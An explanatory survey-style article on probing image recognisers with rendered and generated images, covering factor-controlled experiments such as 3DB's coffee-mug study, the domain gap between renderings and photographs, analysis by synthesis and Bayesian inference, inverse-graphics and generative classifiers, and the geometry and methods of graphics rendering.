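# Testing Vision Models with Controllable Synthetic Images, and the Gap Between Generated and Real Images

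## What it means to test a vision model with generated images

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns information about its content, such as a label, a caption, the pose of an object, or a list of numbers for other programs to use. Researchers usually judge these models by their accuracy on labelled photographs. Accuracy measures how often the answers are right, but not which properties of the image led to them. A model that finds mugs by their handles will fail on different images from one that finds them by the coffee inside, even if both have the same accuracy. To tell such models apart, researchers generate images, change one property at a time, such as the mug's pose or surface, and record how the answer changes.

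We call the model under test the recogniser and the system that makes the images the generator. The generator is either a graphics renderer, which computes a picture from a 3D scene file much as a video game does, or a learned image model.

### The recognisers

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose best-known version has 1,000 classes, such as "coffee mug". Before choosing a label, a classifier computes feature vectors, which are long lists of numbers that encode information extracted from the image.

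Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and the ResNet family, pass the same small filters over every part of the image, layer after layer. If a mug in the image moves left, the pattern of filter responses moves left with it. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and combine information from all the patches at every layer. CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, has one network for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify an image with CLIP, a user writes several candidate captions ("a photo of a mug", "a photo of a vase") and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's.

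### The experiment

Let z be a list of settings for a scene's object, pose, surface, background and light. The generator G turns these settings into an image, x = G(z), and the recogniser f returns an answer, f(x). The experimenter then changes one entry to get a second list, z′, and compares f(G(z)) with f(G(z′)).

Suppose the first image shows a white mug standing upright on a table. The second image differs only in pose, with the mug lying on its side. The third differs from the second only in surface, with a zebra-skin texture in place of the white. Because the third image differs from the first in both pose and surface, a wrong label on it could come from either change or from the two together. The experimenter needs a fourth image, an upright mug with the zebra-skin texture, to separate these possibilities.

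Combinations of factors matter in practice. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a software framework for tests of this kind and tries it on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network was generally very accurate on a rendered orange at double zoom, but it failed at that zoom in front of one well-lit mountain scene. Varying only the zoom or only the background would have missed this failure. Testing every combination can require many images, because k factors with two values each give 2^k scenes. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) reduces this number with a method from the classical statistics of experiments. It uses a structured subset of as few as 2^(k−p) images, then applies an analysis of variance to apportion the recogniser's errors among the factors.

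A factor is one setting of the generator that the experimenter can vary by itself. A cue is a property of the image that the recogniser can use to reach its answer, such as outline, texture, shading or colour. Changing one factor can change several cues. Tipping the mug changes only its pose, but this alters the outline, moves the highlights, brings the inside of the mug into view and may hide the handle. If the recogniser's label then changes, the experimenter knows that the pose was responsible, but not which of the altered cues caused the change.

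Leclerc and colleagues found that accuracy on a rendered mug dropped when its interior was visible, which could have several explanations. They noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually have coffee in them, and guessed that the network relied partly on the contents. To test this, they wrote a control that fills the mug with water, milk and coffee in chosen proportions, and varied the liquid while keeping the viewpoint fixed. The network's prediction was the same for all liquids at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. With coffee in the mug, "coffee mug" was the most likely prediction, and diluting the coffee with water or milk shifted predictions toward labels such as "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle".

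A nuisance factor is one that should not change the correct answer. Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the question. Pose is a nuisance for a program that has to name the mug, but a robot arm needs to know the mug's pose to pick it up.

Two further terms describe how a recogniser responds to a change. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, write φ(x) for the feature vector of image x and g for a transformation of the image, such as a mirror flip. The representation is equivariant with g if there is a map M_g such that

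φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x) for every image x.

In other words, the transformation alone determines how the vector changes. Lenc and Vedaldi require M_g to be simple, for example linear, and to be the same for all images. Without the simplicity requirement, the definition would rule out very little, because any invertible φ has a map that undoes φ, flips the image, and applies φ again. Their clearest example is HOG, an older hand-designed representation that records edge directions in a grid of cells. Mirroring the picture of the mug reorders the entries of its HOG vector in a fixed way.

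Invariance is the special case in which M_g leaves the vector unchanged. The same definitions apply to rendered scenes, with a change of settings in place of g. A recogniser can be invariant at one stage but not at another. For example, a classifier may output "mug" both before and after the tip even though its feature vectors for the two images differ considerably.

### Why photographs leave the cause open

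Objects in photographs often appear in the same positions and surroundings. Mugs stand upright on tables with coffee in them, and boats appear with water. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, showed how much a test score can hide as a result. They compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small local patches over the whole image. The network's average precision on boats was 77.2%, not far from the Fisher-vector model's 70.9%, and their scores on horses were nearly equal, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

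Bach and colleagues then traced each model's score back to the pixels that contributed to it. The deep network's score for "boat" came mostly from the boat, while the Fisher-vector model's came mostly from the water below it. For one horse photograph, nearly all of the Fisher-vector model's evidence came from the bottom-left corner, which contained a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports similar tags in about 20% of the horse images in the set. The test photographs had the same tags and water as the training photographs, so the model's test score could not reveal that it relied on them.

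*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) concludes that such classifiers will fail on a sailing boat on a trailer. This prediction is very plausible, but testing it properly requires an image of a boat the classifier already recognises and another of the same boat on a trailer, with nothing else changed. Collections of photographs rarely contain such pairs. A photograph of a different boat on a trailer, taken in a car park at noon, differs from the harbour pictures in many ways. The same problem arises with the tipped mug. If a model fails to recognise one in a photograph, the cause may be the pose, the missing coffee, a floor in place of the usual table, or a hidden handle.

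Careful photography can separate some of these factors. Bach and colleagues erased the copyright tag from a horse picture and found that the Fisher-vector model's evidence map changed completely, while the deep network's hardly changed. This is a good one-factor experiment on a photograph, but it works because a tag in a corner is easy to remove. Changing the viewpoint of an existing photograph is much harder. Other researchers have photographed objects on turntables from set angles. One such collection, ETH-80, has 80 objects from 41 viewpoints each. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, regard these collections as difficult and costly to make and lacking in variety. They rendered 3D models instead, including 1,261 different chairs. Their study is close to the basic scheme above. They set the scene parameters, rendered the images, fed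 them to three convolutional networks and compared the feature vectors factor by factor. They could not do this analysis on ImageNet photographs because they had no control over what the photographs contained.

### Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo's argument

The case against relying on photographs predates deep networks. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) criticized Caltech101, then the standard test of object recognition. It contained 9,144 photographs in 101 categories plus a background class. Chance performance was below 1% and the best systems scored above 60%, which many researchers saw as progress.

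Pinto and colleagues built a model that should have failed, because it had no mechanism for handling changes in an object's position, size or pose. It imitated only area V1, the first stage of visual processing in the primate cortex, using 96 filters that respond to edges at various orientations and scales, followed by a linear classifier. Yet it scored 61% with 15 training images per category and 67% with 30, as good as or better than most published systems.

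Either neuroscientists had overlooked a good model of vision or Caltech101 was a poor test. To find out which, Pinto and colleagues rendered images of cars and planes from 3D models and gradually widened the range of positions, sizes and rotations. This task had only two categories, compared with 102 in Caltech101. The vision model's accuracy fell quickly as the variation increased, eventually reaching 50%, the same as guessing. Increasing the number of training images from 100 to 1,530 per category raised accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points at the one variation level for which they report the figure.

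They argued that the photographs in Caltech101 contained little of the variation that makes recognition hard, because photographers choose their shots. Objects were framed in conventional ways, against backgrounds typical of their category. For a fixed number of images, they suggested, a synthetic set may well be more natural than a collection of snapshots, since it covers more of the ways an object can appear. They also valued being able to raise the difficulty step by step as models improved. They did not offer the cars and planes as a new standard test, and they pointed out that their images left out lighting, occlusion and deformation.

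### What the experimenter gains

Fouhey, Gupta and Zisserman (2016) briefly state the benefits of the method in *From Images to 3D Shape Attributes*. They had trained a convolutional network on photographs of sculptures to judge properties of 3D shape, such as whether a surface has flat parts, and they wanted to know whether it had actually learned about shape. They called their method "analysis by synthesizing stimuli". The name echoes analysis by synthesis, in which a program explains an image by searching for the generator settings that would produce it, but in their experiments only the experimenter uses the generator.

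The first advantage they name is that the cause of a change is known. Only one setting differs between the two images, so a different answer must come from that setting. For the mug this means that the experimenter can blame the tip and rule out the table. (As the coffee showed, the cause is known as a factor, which may still be several cues.)

Synthesis also allows changes too small or too spread out to find in photographs. Fouhey and colleagues rendered the shapes defined by ‖x‖_p = 1. The shape is an octahedron at p = 1 and a sphere at p = 2, and it approaches a cube as p grows. Raising p slightly above 2 flattens the whole sphere almost imperceptibly, and the experimenter can plot the network's flatness prediction against p. The experimenter could likewise tilt a mug one degree at a time.

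Finally, the experimenter can show things that are practically impossible to photograph, such as the zebra mug. Leclerc and colleagues put animal skins, including zebra, on rendered household objects, including mugs. Images whose cues point to different classes are called cue-conflict images. Fouhey and colleagues made two shape cues conflict, using objects with the outline of a sphere and the shading of a cube, or the reverse. Their network used both cues, but changing the shading affected its judgement of flatness far more than changing the outline did.

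The main disadvantage they concede is that the method needs a good synthetic model in which the factors of interest can be controlled.

### Is the recogniser reacting to the rendering?

A harder problem is that a recogniser trained on photographs may respond to the fact that an image is generated. A rendered mug, for example, may have a surface that is too clean, edges that are too sharp, and a shadow that is slightly wrong. The domain gap is the systematic difference between generated and real images, or the change in a recogniser's behaviour that this difference causes. Pinto and colleagues largely avoided this gap because they both trained and tested their classifier on rendered cars and planes. Most later experiments use renderings to test a recogniser trained on photographs.

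R(z) is the photograph one would get by building scene z and photographing it, and G(z) is the generated image of the same scene. The experimenter wants to compare the recogniser's scores on photographs, f(R(z)) and f(R(z′)), but actually compares its scores on generated images, f(G(z)) and f(G(z′)). If rendering lowers the score by the same amount in both scenes, the difference between the scores is unaffected. But the amount may differ between scenes. For example, the renderer might reproduce the outside of a mug well and the inside badly. If tipping the mug exposed the inside, the experimenter would see an effect of pose that would not appear in photographs.

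*3DB* shows that this is a practical worry. ResNet-18 correctly classified a rendered mug, in an easy pose on a white background, 13.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. For the bowl, the figures were 17.5% and 84.0%. But the model did better on the rendered lemon (100%) than on photographed lemons (76.0%). Leclerc and colleagues describe their objects as correctly classified "at a reasonable rate" in such plain settings, which overstates the result for the mug. The gap is also hard to interpret, because it compares one empty 3D mug without surroundings with many different mugs in kitchens and offices. The cause may be the rendering, the lack of coffee in the mug, or that particular mug.

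A recogniser that cannot interpret generated images can look robust. If it labels the upright mug, the tipped mug and the zebra mug all as "vase", its output is invariant. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) similarly warns that apparent invariance could be mere insensitivity when images come from a completely different domain than the training data.

For this reason, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether their network could interpret the rendered solids before they drew any conclusions about cues. They confirmed that its predictions rose and fell with the true shape, and they regarded any further analysis as useless otherwise. The same check on the mug would start with the plain upright image. If a recogniser gets that image wrong, its results on the other images show little about the effect of tipping or zebra skin. Even a recogniser that gets it right may fail on the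 next image because of the rendering.

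## Analysis by synthesis: recognition as the inversion of an image generator

Analysis by synthesis treats vision as the reverse of image generation, in which recognizing an image means finding the scene settings that would have produced it. An early version of the idea dates from the 1860s, when the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the light reaching the eye does not determine what is in front of the viewer, so seeing must involve unconsciously inferring the light's probable causes. About a century later, the mathematician Ulf Grenander began developing pattern theory, which describes a family of patterns, such as the outlines of hands, by a random process that generates them. It treats recognition as recovering the hidden variables of that process.

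Yuille and Kersten (2006), in *Vision as Bayesian inference*, build on both. They start from the ambiguity of images, which they illustrate with letters. If a program makes pictures by scattering whole letters over a page, there is little doubt about which letters made a given picture. If the program can also scatter bars and broken pieces of letters, the same picture can arise in more than one way. A "B" with a strip missing might be a whole B behind a white bar, invisible against the page, or fragments that happen to line up. Yuille and Kersten consider the fragments more likely. If the bar is black and visible, the whole B becomes the better explanation.

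### Fit and frequency

Bayes' rule makes this kind of judgement exact. Let x be the image and z the scene settings, as before. Then

p(z | x) ∝ p(x | z) p(z).

The likelihood, p(x | z), is high if scene z would produce an image like x. The prior, p(z), is how common such scenes are, without regard to the image. Their product, rescaled so that the values for all scenes sum to 1, is the posterior p(z | x), the probability of the scene given the image.

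Suppose a tightly cropped picture shows almost nothing but the round mouth of a mug. The mug could be upright with the camera pointing straight down, or on its side with its mouth towards the camera. A faint shadow fits the upright mug slightly better, so say the likelihoods are 0.6 for the upright mug and 0.5 for the mug on its side. If the priors are 0.30 and 0.02, and all other scenes fit too badly to matter, the products are 0.18 and 0.01. The posterior for the upright mug is then 0.18/0.19, or about 0.95.

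The rare pose has a lower posterior, although it fits the image almost as well. Its likelihood would have to be more than 15 times that of the upright pose to outweigh the prior. Even a recogniser that made perfect use of the image would therefore call a mug on its side "upright" in this example. If an experimenter renders the two poses equally often, the priors become equal and the posterior for "upright" falls to 0.55. A recogniser trained on photographs still reflects the pose frequencies in those photographs, so some of its errors on rare poses may come from its prior rather than from difficulty reading the image.

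### Render and compare

With many factors, no program can check every scene. It has to search, usually by a loop known as render-and-compare. The program proposes settings z, renders G(z), measures how closely the result matches the observed image, and revises the settings. A common version, the Metropolis rule, replaces the current settings z with new settings z′ with probability

min(1, p(x | z′) p(z′) / [p(x | z) p(z)]),

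provided that a proposal from z to z′ is as likely as one from z′ to z. In the mug example, the program always accepts a move from "on its side" to "upright", and accepts the opposite move one time in 18. Accepting some worse scenes lets it escape from an explanation that is merely better than its neighbours. Over a long run it spends about 95% of its time on the upright mug, which is the posterior, and it never has to add up the probabilities of all possible scenes.

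Blind proposals would make the search too long, so Yuille and Kersten suggest using quick, local evidence to make proposals and the generator to check them. In one of their drawings, the edges suggest an E, an F or a set of parallel bars, and the F is the best explanation because it accounts for almost all of the edges. They also describe a program that divides photographs into faces, text and background regions. Its face detector proposed a face in the bark of a tree, but the program rejected the proposal after comparing the image with what its face model could generate.

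### A theory of vision and an instrument for testing it

In these examples, the theory is that the brain or program contains an image generator and uses it to explain what it receives. In the experiments of the previous section, the generator was test equipment outside the recogniser, and ResNet-18 itself had no means of producing images.

Testing a recogniser with a generator does not require believing the theory of analysis by synthesis. The experiment needs a generator that changes one setting at a time and a recogniser that can interpret the images, regardless of how the recogniser works internally. The experiment with coffee in the rendered mug would be just as informative if neuroscientists showed that brains never synthesise anything.

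Yuille and Kersten support analysis by synthesis but are wary of studying vision with artificial stimuli, which they warn can lead to faulty generalisations. They compare such studies to judging a soldier by his skill with a water pistol, and point out that many algorithms recover depth from pairs of random-dot patterns but do terribly on natural images. The stimuli they criticised were much simpler than a rendered kitchen, but their concern is an early version of the worry about the domain gap. Two years later, Pinto and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, that rendered images may cover more of natural variation than snapshots do.

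Probing takes from analysis by synthesis the practice of describing an image by the settings that produced it. It can also use the ideal observer, a calculation of the best performance that the images and priors allow. If a cropped picture hardly distinguishes two poses, a recogniser's failure to tell them apart is not a defect.

### Programs that search for the scene

For a long time, the main practical objections to analysis by synthesis were the search it requires and the work of building a generator for each problem. Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues (2015) tried to reduce both with *Picture*, a programming language in which the user writes a short program that generates a random scene and renders it. General-purpose software then searches for the random choices that best explain an observed image.

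Their face program uses eight sets of about 100 numbers to set the shape and texture of the nose, eyes, outline and lips, and it has further settings for light and camera. Changing these numbers one at a time was slow, so they used a method that changes many at once. They also ran the program about 100,000 times with no image to match and stored the resulting faces. Given a new image, the software looked up stored faces with similar features and proposed variations on them. Only one proposal in ten came from the stored faces, but over 50 runs of each version, the search was faster and more accurate with them than without them.

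A second program estimated the 3D poses of people in about 50 images. Many of the people were sitting and partly hidden. On average, the program placed the head, arms and feet more accurately than the Deformable Parts Model, a standard 2D detector. Its prior allowed knees to bend only in natural ways, which limited the possible positions of legs that the camera could not see. Kulkarni and colleagues chose the images to show the strengths of a graphics model, and they acknowledge that the detector was much faster. The comparison shows that knowledge of bodies helps when parts are hidden, but it is too small and selective to show that search is generally better than detection.

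Dependence on a good generator is harder to remove. If a program compares pixels, a correct pose rendered in the wrong colour can score worse than a wrong pose in the right colour. *Picture* lets the user compare outlines or neural network feature vectors instead, and allow for some error in the rendering. The face program used both raw pixels and features from a network trained on ImageNet.

Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021), in *NeMo*, render features instead of pixels. They attach learned features to the surface of a 3D mesh, project them into a feature map for a proposed pose, and compare this map with the one a convolutional network computes from the photograph. The features vary little with an object's colour and exact shape, so one mesh can represent many different mugs. The match also changes smoothly enough with pose that the program can improve the pose by gradient descent, adjusting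 it repeatedly to reduce the mismatch. They tested the method on PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs of rigid objects with matching 3D models, and reported exceptional robustness to partial occlusion and to views absent from training.

This simplifies the generator but relies more on the network. If the network's features barely differ between two poses, no amount of search will tell those poses apart. A program that outputs only feature maps also cannot produce a picture of a zebra-skin mug for testing another recogniser.

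### Inversion in a single pass

Primates extract rich information from an image in 150 milliseconds or less, according to *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing* (Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues, 2020). That leaves little or no time for a loop of rendering and checking. Yuille and Kersten argue that if the first proposals are strong enough, the percept can occur before any checking begins. This reconciles the theory with fast recognition of easy images, but it also means that the generator isn't used at the moment those images are recognised.

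Yildirim and colleagues trained a convolutional network, adapted from AlexNet, to recover a generator's settings from a picture. The generator was the Basel Face Model, a statistical model of 3D faces built from scans, with settings for shape, texture, light and pose. The training pictures were faces rendered with random settings. The trained network needs a single pass per picture, while a conventional search needed hundreds of iterations to reach a similar average quality. On real photographs, the network gave recognisable reconstructions if the faces had neutral expressions and little occlusion.

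Yildirim and colleagues then compared the network with recordings from macaques that had viewed photographs of 25 people in seven poses. Responses in the first of three groups of face-selective areas depended mainly on pose. The second group responded similarly to mirror-image poses, and responses in the third followed identity across views. They summarised each area by three coefficients, for pose, mirror symmetry and identity, and did the same for three layers of the network. The two sets of coefficients correlated at r = 0.96, compared with 0.36 for VGG, a network trained to identify people. VGG's responses varied less with viewpoint than those in the monkeys' brains, and none of its layers resembled the mirror-symmetric stage. Three coefficients at three levels make only nine numbers, so the correlation of 0.96 does not show that the network is a near-perfect model of the cells.

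Yildirim and colleagues also asked people whether two faces belonged to the same person, in three experiments of 96 trials each. Depending on the experiment, the second face was an ordinary rendering, a stone-like sculpture without skin texture, or a flattened and distorted texture. The inverse-graphics network's similarity scores correlated with people's answers at 0.71, 0.62 and 0.55, respectively. VGG did about as well on ordinary faces but significantly worse on the other two kinds. Part of the inverse-graphics network's advantage came from a weight between shape and texture, which the researchers set separately for each experiment and which VGG's features did not allow. They regard this flexibility as a benefit of representing shape and texture separately, but it also gives their model an extra adjustable parameter.

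Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) qualify the result with a larger comparison in *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. They trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks. One learned to recover the settings of the Basel Face Model. Two learned to identify people, one from Basel renderings and one from photographs. Two more learned to compress and reconstruct images, one using renderings and the other photographs. The last learned to classify images into the ImageNet categories. They then had 864 people arrange pairs of faces by how different they looked.

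For randomly chosen frontal Basel faces, no network predicted people's judgements significantly better than another. Guo and colleagues therefore used the generators to search for pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed most. On such pairs of Basel faces in varied poses, the inverse-rendering network and the network that reconstructed photographs did best. On photorealistic faces from StyleGAN3, a learned generator, the network that identified people from photographs did best, together with the ImageNet network on the pairs chosen for disagreement. With all conditions pooled, these two and the inverse-rendering network were statistically tied, and all six networks fell well short of the agreement between people.

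The inverse-rendering network had an advantage on Basel faces because it had trained on them. This training cannot fully explain its better performance, because the network that learned to identify Basel faces had the same advantage and did worse on the optimised pairs. Learning to recover the scene seems to help. But the theory of face perception that was best supported depended on which generator made the test faces, and a study using only Basel faces would have missed this.

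### Letting a generator choose the label

A generator can also classify images without recovering pose or light, if the class is the only setting it has to recover. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) did this for handwritten digits. The program learned a separate distribution of images for each digit and classified a new image by how well each distribution accounted for it. The researchers wanted to protect against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a recogniser fail.

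Schott and colleagues attacked their own model in many ways, including one attack designed around its structure. Some attacks limited the number of altered pixels, while others limited the overall size of the change or the largest change to any one pixel. They reported state-of-the-art robustness under all three limits. The changes that fooled the model mostly pushed the image towards the point where a person would also hesitate between the original digit and the model's answer. We would hope for this from a recogniser that explains the whole image, but isolated digits are among the easiest images to generate.

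Text-to-image models extended the approach to ordinary objects. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images using a caption. Their procedure adds noise to the test image, has the model remove it once for each candidate caption, and chooses the caption whose reconstruction is closest to the original. If all captions have equal priors, this approximates Bayes' rule, with the caption in place of z. The earlier objection about computation applies here too, because each additional caption needs its own reconstruction.

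On cue-conflict images, the diffusion model Imagen followed shape rather than texture in 99% of its decisions and Stable Diffusion did so in 93%, compared with an average of 96% for people. Jaini and colleagues also found near-human accuracy on unusual kinds of image and a closer match to human errors than in earlier models. However, these generators differ from ordinary classifiers in architecture, size and training data as well as in how they reach a label, so the comparison doesn't establish which difference explains the results. Wolff and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of the advantage just by filtering fine detail out of the images they gave to an ordinary classifier.

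Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, removed most of these confounds with joint energy-based models. Such a network computes a score s(x, y) for image x and label y. Comparing the scores of different labels gives an ordinary classifier,

p(y | x) = exp s(x, y) / Σ_y′ exp s(x, y′),

and adding up exp s(x, y) over the labels gives, apart from a constant factor, the probability p(x) of the image itself. Since log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x), the researchers could train the same network on either term or on a mixture. They gave log p(x) a weight α and log p(y | x) a weight 1 − α, rescaled the terms to have comparable influence, and trained 11 versions from α = 0 to α = 1.

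They compared these networks with people on six benchmarks and report that an intermediate α was best on every one. The best value was about 0.3 for attending to the image regions that people find informative, 0.5 for judging gloss, and 0.8 for matching people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. The gloss result revises the finding by Storrs and colleagues (2021) that a generative network predicted human gloss judgements better than a classifier. In the new comparison, which held the architecture fixed, the pure classifier beat the purely generative network, and a mixture beat both.

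The failure of the purely generative version is partly to be expected, because at α = 1 the network learns only p(x), and without training on labels it is at a severe disadvantage on any benchmark that requires them. Unlike the classifiers of Jaini and colleagues, it did not learn from captions either. Chang Ortega and colleagues found that shape bias rose steadily with α, to nearly 0.7 in the best mixtures, but they left α = 1 out of one shape analysis because its scores were unreliable. These results are good evidence that generative training increases shape bias, but weaker evidence that too much of it makes a network's shape bias less human.

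Recognisers that contain a generator still need controlled tests. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion classifiers for errors in matching attributes to objects, for effects of size and order, and for dependence on the background. They found biases that differ from those of models such as CLIP. Some dependence on the background is expected because the method measures reconstruction error over the whole picture, so the table in the background can affect a caption's score as much as the mug does.

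## Graphics renderers: images with set pose, light and material

According to the survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020), a graphics renderer's scene file defines the geometry, materials, lights and camera. An experimenter can vary the settings of each, and the file records their true values, so nobody has to estimate them from the picture. Sometimes a recorded value is also the correct answer. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) describes a test that uses rendered clocks, scales and thermometers with random readings, where the label comes from the pointer's position.

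### From mesh to picture

The geometry of a mug is usually a mesh, a set of points in space, called vertices, joined into small triangles. A texture is a flat image that the renderer wraps around the mesh. Each vertex also has UV coordinates, which give its place in the texture, so a zebra skin can replace white glaze without changing the shape. The material determines how the surface reflects light, through properties such as how rough or metallic it is.

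Scans often fail to separate an object's texture from its material. Leclerc and colleagues, who scanned some of the objects for 3DB, note that building a model from photographs cannot capture how metallic or reflective a surface is and tends to store reflections as part of the object's colour. A highlight on a scanned mug, for example, then turns with the mug as if painted on. Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the reflectance and roughness of their scanned objects by hand.

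Light can come from lamps placed in the scene or from an environment map, a 360-degree photograph with a brightness range wide enough to serve as a light source. The background can be a plain colour, the same environment map, or a full 3D scene. The camera has a position, a direction and a focal length.

### Turning and moving the object

Let x point right, y up and z away from the camera, which sits at the origin. The mesh file gives each vertex v relative to the centre of the mug. Three matrices turn the mug about its vertical axis (yaw), about the left-right axis (pitch) and about the line of sight (roll). With semicolons between rows, they are

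R_yaw(α) = [cos α, 0, sin α; 0, 1, 0; −sin α, 0, cos α]

R_pitch(β) = [1, 0, 0; 0, cos β, −sin β; 0, sin β, cos β]

R_roll(γ) = [cos γ, −sin γ, 0; sin γ, cos γ, 0; 0, 0, 1].

The renderer then moves every vertex to

v′ = R_roll(γ) R_pitch(β) R_yaw(α) v + t,

where the translation t puts the mug in its place in front of the camera.

Suppose the tip of the handle is at (6, 0, 0) and the centre of the mouth is at (0, 5, 0), in centimetres. A yaw of 90° moves the tip to (0, 0, −6), so the handle points at the camera, and leaves the mouth in place. A pitch of −90° moves the mouth to (0, 0, −5), so the camera points straight into the mug. A roll of 90° lays the mug on its side with its mouth to the left.

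Three angles in a data file define a pose only if the order of the turns is also known. For example, yawing a mug by 90° and then rolling it by 90° leaves it on its side, with its mouth to the left and its handle towards the camera. Rolling it first leaves the mouth facing away from the camera and the handle on top.

The renderer projects a point at (x, y, z) to (fx/z, fy/z) in the image, where z is the distance from the camera and f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, a mug 10 cm tall is 100 pixels tall at half a metre and 50 pixels tall at a metre, with a quarter of the area. Distance also changes proportions. If the handle points at the camera and is 6 cm closer than the centre of the mug, it is enlarged by 14% relative to the centre at half a metre but only 3% at two metres. Increasing the focal length, by contrast, enlarges everything by the same factor.

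"Size" can mean different factors in different systems. The PUG datasets, described below, scale the object, while *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 2,618 meshes with a Blender pipeline, moves the camera. In its tests of 20 recognisers, camera distance had the largest average linear effect of nine factors. Rotation is also ambiguous, because rolling the camera tilts the whole picture, while rolling the object leaves the background level.

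### Rasterisation, path tracing and gradients

Rasterisation projects each triangle onto the pixel grid, keeps the nearest one at each pixel, and colours the pixel with a formula for the light at that point. It is fast enough for video games. The basic formula treats each surface in isolation, so shadows, reflections and light bouncing from a table onto a mug need separate approximations.

Path tracing follows light backwards from the camera to a surface, then in a random direction to another surface, and so on until it reaches a light source. Averaging many such paths produces soft shadows and bounced light without special techniques. However, the noise falls only with the square root of the number of paths, so halving the noise takes four times as many paths. The pipeline in *Spatial-Zero* (2026) uses 64 samples per pixel for images of 512 × 512 pixels, or nearly 17 million samples per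 image.

Leclerc and colleagues chose Blender as a compromise between fidelity, speed and ease of use. They mention Mitsuba, a research renderer, for users who need more accurate lighting, and rasterisation engines for those who need real-time images and can accept less realism.

Differentiable rendering is a property that either method can have. Such a renderer supplies the derivative of the image with respect to the scene settings. By the chain rule,

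∂f(G(z))/∂z = (∂f/∂x)(∂G/∂z),

where f is now the recogniser's score for "mug". This tells the experimenter which small turn of the mug would lower the score fastest, without rendering every possible turn.

Standard rasterisation doesn't give usable gradients for an object's pose, because a pixel at the edge of a mug shows either the mug or the table. Most tiny rotations don't change which one it shows, and then one more switches it abruptly. *Soft Rasterizer* (2019) instead blends all triangles at each pixel, weighted by a probability. This makes the gradients usable but may soften edges, and a recogniser may react to that. Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020) describe a fast differentiable rasteriser in *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering*. They distinguish it from differentiable simulations of light transport, which handle effects such as indirect light but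 generally take longer.

An experimenter can also search without gradients. Galella and colleagues render a batch of scenes, rank them by the recogniser's score, and draw the next batch from around the best ones. This works with any renderer but needs many images. Gradients are most useful for finding the worst scene. Leclerc and colleagues mainly wanted to know how a recogniser does on average as the scene varies, so a realistic renderer without gradients was enough.

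### 3DB: from a hypothesis to a test

A 3DB user supplies meshes, environments and a recogniser, then chooses a set of controls. Some controls take the current 3D scene and some parameters and return a new scene, so the user can chain them, for example to turn a mug, change its texture and then zoom in. Others alter the finished image, for example by adding noise. A search policy determines which combinations of parameter values to render, and the simplest policy renders every point on a grid. A central program sends the scenes to many machines and logs the settings and predictions. In one test, each image of a room took 15 seconds to render and 3DB produced about 100 images per second, which implies that around 1,500 were being rendered at once.

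The software can also save a map from each pixel to the point it shows on the object's surface. Leclerc and colleagues used these maps to colour each part of an object by the recogniser's accuracy on images in which that part was visible. The coloured mug showed that accuracy fell when the interior was visible, which led to the coffee experiment described earlier.

The map alone did not show what caused the drop. The inside of an upright mug is visible only from above, so the unusual angle could have caused it rather than the mug's contents. The coffee experiment therefore used a grid search over viewpoints that showed the interior. Every liquid was rendered from each viewpoint, so the angle could not account for differences between liquids. One author went from the guess about coffee to the result in less than a day.

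The main result, that the label stayed the same for all liquids at only 20.7% of the viewpoints, is easy to over-interpret. A viewpoint counts as unstable if the label changes for even one mixture, so adding more mixtures could lower the figure but not raise it. The figure also needs a baseline, such as how often the label changes when the outside of the mug is slightly tinted. This mug was hard for the network to classify even on a white background, so its labels may have been unstable to begin with. The shift away from "coffee mug" as the coffee became weaker is better evidence. However, the network may be responding to a dark disc inside a pale ring rather than to coffee, and a mug of black paint would be a useful control for this.

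In another study, Leclerc and colleagues rendered the mug in 408 environments with random poses and scales. The network did best in environments with tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and worst in those with tags such as "indoor", "city" and "building". This is not what we would expect if it relied on a mug's typical surroundings, such as kitchens and offices. It made more errors when the background was more complex, as measured by the amount of edges. It also predicted objects that were not there, and its second most frequent label was "birdhouse" by the pond and "traffic light" on the sidewalk.

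So for this mug, a plain background helped more than a typical one. But lighting varied along with clutter, because the environment maps also lit the mug, and a field under an open sky gives very different light from a room with one window. An experimenter could separate the effects of lighting and clutter by lighting the mug with one map and showing another behind it.

### PUG: crossing factors or changing one at a time

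Meta made its PUG (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics) datasets with Unreal Engine, a game engine. According to *PUG* (2023), the researchers imported 3D assets into the engine, compiled the result into a program, and wrote a Python library that sends it scene settings and receives images. They released the images with a table of each image's settings.

PUG: Animals contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations:

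70 × 64 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 215,040 images.

At about a second per image on each of 64 graphics processors, rendering them took around an hour.

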